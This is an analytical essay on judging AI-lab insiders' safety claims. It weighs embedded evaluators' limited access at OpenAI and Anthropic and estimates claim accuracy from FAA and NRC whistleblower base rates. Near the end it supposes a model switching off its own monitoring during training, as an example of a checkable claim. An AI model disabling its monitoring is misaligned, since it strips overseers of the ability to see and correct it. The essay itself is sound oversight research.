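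These terms also make it risky for employees to take complaints to the embedded assessors. If an employee contacts them without OpenAI's advance approval, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

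Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar limits. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, without payment from the company, and OpenAI will decide on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee will get the unredacted report, so the board could learn that such a model was dangerous without the public finding out.

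This restriction matters because some dangers appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the released version may fail to confirm a true claim about an earlier version.

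Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself disclosed the social ties and said that it works from a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff. These are good reasons not to treat METR's judgment as equal to a regulator's. They matter less for a claim that depends on a dated test log than for one that depends on how worrying the results are.

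Embedded evaluators can therefore probably confirm many claims about what a company tested, when, and with what result. Their failure to confirm a claim is weaker evidence, particularly if the claim depends on testimony or on an internal model.

### Reasons to expect more or less accuracy

Insiders' claims about AI might be more accurate than the average report to a regulator. Many of these insiders are researchers with years of technical training, while the SEC receives thousands of tips from people who have never worked for the companies they accuse. Germany's federal office was far more likely to forward reports from staff than from people without a work connection. This suggests that access to an organization helps, but doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

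The fact that people stand to lose a lot by speaking out is weaker evidence for their claims than it seems. In the earlier model of a pharmacist's decision, larger losses mean people must be surer before they report, so those with weak evidence stay silent. Suppose an AI researcher would lose $2 million by speaking and a further $25,000 if she turned out to be wrong, and values exposing a real danger at $2.5 million. With no reward, she should speak only if she is at least 80% sure. But if she thinks humanity's survival is at stake, she might value exposing the danger at $100 million, and would then need to be only 2% sure.

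Giving up $2 million is thus good evidence that she is sincere and thinks the matter important, but much weaker evidence that she is right, especially when she is warning of a catastrophe. It is better evidence that she is right about something ordinary, such as a missing document, because few people would give up that much money over a document they only suspected was missing.

Claims about AI safety may also be less accurate, partly because AI has few agreed standards. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. If evaluators with such good access are unsure what the evidence means, an employee who sees a fraction of it can easily misread it. The lack of agreed standards also makes true claims harder to confirm.

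Few investigators can check claims about secret models, so someone who makes a mistaken claim is unlikely to be refuted and has less to lose by being wrong. Many accurate claims will also go unconfirmed.

Shared beliefs are a more serious problem for forecasts. A senior colleague's agreement gave the departing Anthropic researcher's warning some support, but the two may have read the same papers and discussed the same arguments for years. If those arguments contain a mistake, both are likely to have made it. Evaluators who share offices and friends with AI researchers may have made it too. Shared beliefs matter much less for a claim that a test was skipped, since they don't make several people misremember whether it took place.

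The silence of other employees is also hard to interpret. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the fired researchers argued their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, colleagues' silence will be weaker evidence against the claims of the next employee who comes forward alone.

None of this evidence measures accuracy directly. Insiders' expertise and access probably make them more reliable about specific facts than the average person who files a report. But when they judge how dangerous a system is, disputed standards and shared beliefs could easily outweigh that advantage.

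### A skipped test and a forecast

Suppose an AI company promised in its published safety framework to run a certain test on every new model, and an engineer there reports that it skipped the test. The substantiation rate for the FAA's disclosures is a reasonable starting point for estimating how likely she is to be right, because those disclosures also come from people with inside knowledge of whether a company followed its safety rules.

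Nobody has measured how accurate the FAA's decisions are. If the FAA confirms between 60% and 90% of true disclosures and rejects between 95% and 99% of untrue ones, its 41% violation rate implies, using the Rogan–Gladen estimator, that 42% to 67% of disclosures are true.

The engineer's company may have worded its promise more loosely than the FAA words its rules. If one in five otherwise correct claims fails as a result, because another test arguably satisfied the promise, the range falls to 33% to 54%. It should rise if the engineer was responsible for running the test, though there are no data on how much.

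The choice of program matters as much as these adjustments. Using the NRC's 22% for reactor concerns and the same assumptions about the investigators would give a range of 20% to 36% before any adjustment for wording. Both ranges apply only to claims specific enough to investigate.

An evaluator could then narrow the range considerably. The table compares an evaluator who can read all the test logs with one whose access is restricted, assuming that both wrongly confirm 2% of untrue claims.

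| Evaluator | Chance that the engineer is right, before the check | If the evaluator confirms her claim | If the evaluator does not confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, confirms 90% of true claims | 33% to 54% | 96% to 98% | 5% to 11% |
| Restricted access, confirms 30% of true claims | 33% to 54% | 88% to 95% | 26% to 45% |

A confirmation from either evaluator would be convincing. But if the evaluator with restricted access found nothing, the engineer would still have a fair chance of being right, and the company could not reasonably claim to have been cleared.

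Now suppose her colleague forecasts that the company's models will cause a global catastrophe by 2036. The estimator needs the share of similar forecasts that investigators have confirmed, and how often they confirm true ones. In 2026, both are zero, because no investigator can confirm an event that has not happened. If investigators also never confirm an untrue forecast, their specificity is 100% and the formula becomes

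*p* = (0 + 1 − 1) / (0 + 1 − 1) = 0/0,

which has no answer. Using the FAA's range instead would mean assuming that forecasts of catastrophe come true about as often as pilots are right about their working hours.

The colleague may have checkable reasons, such as having seen a model switch off its own monitoring during training. An evaluator could look for that in the logs, and the NRC's range would be a rough starting point for that claim alone.
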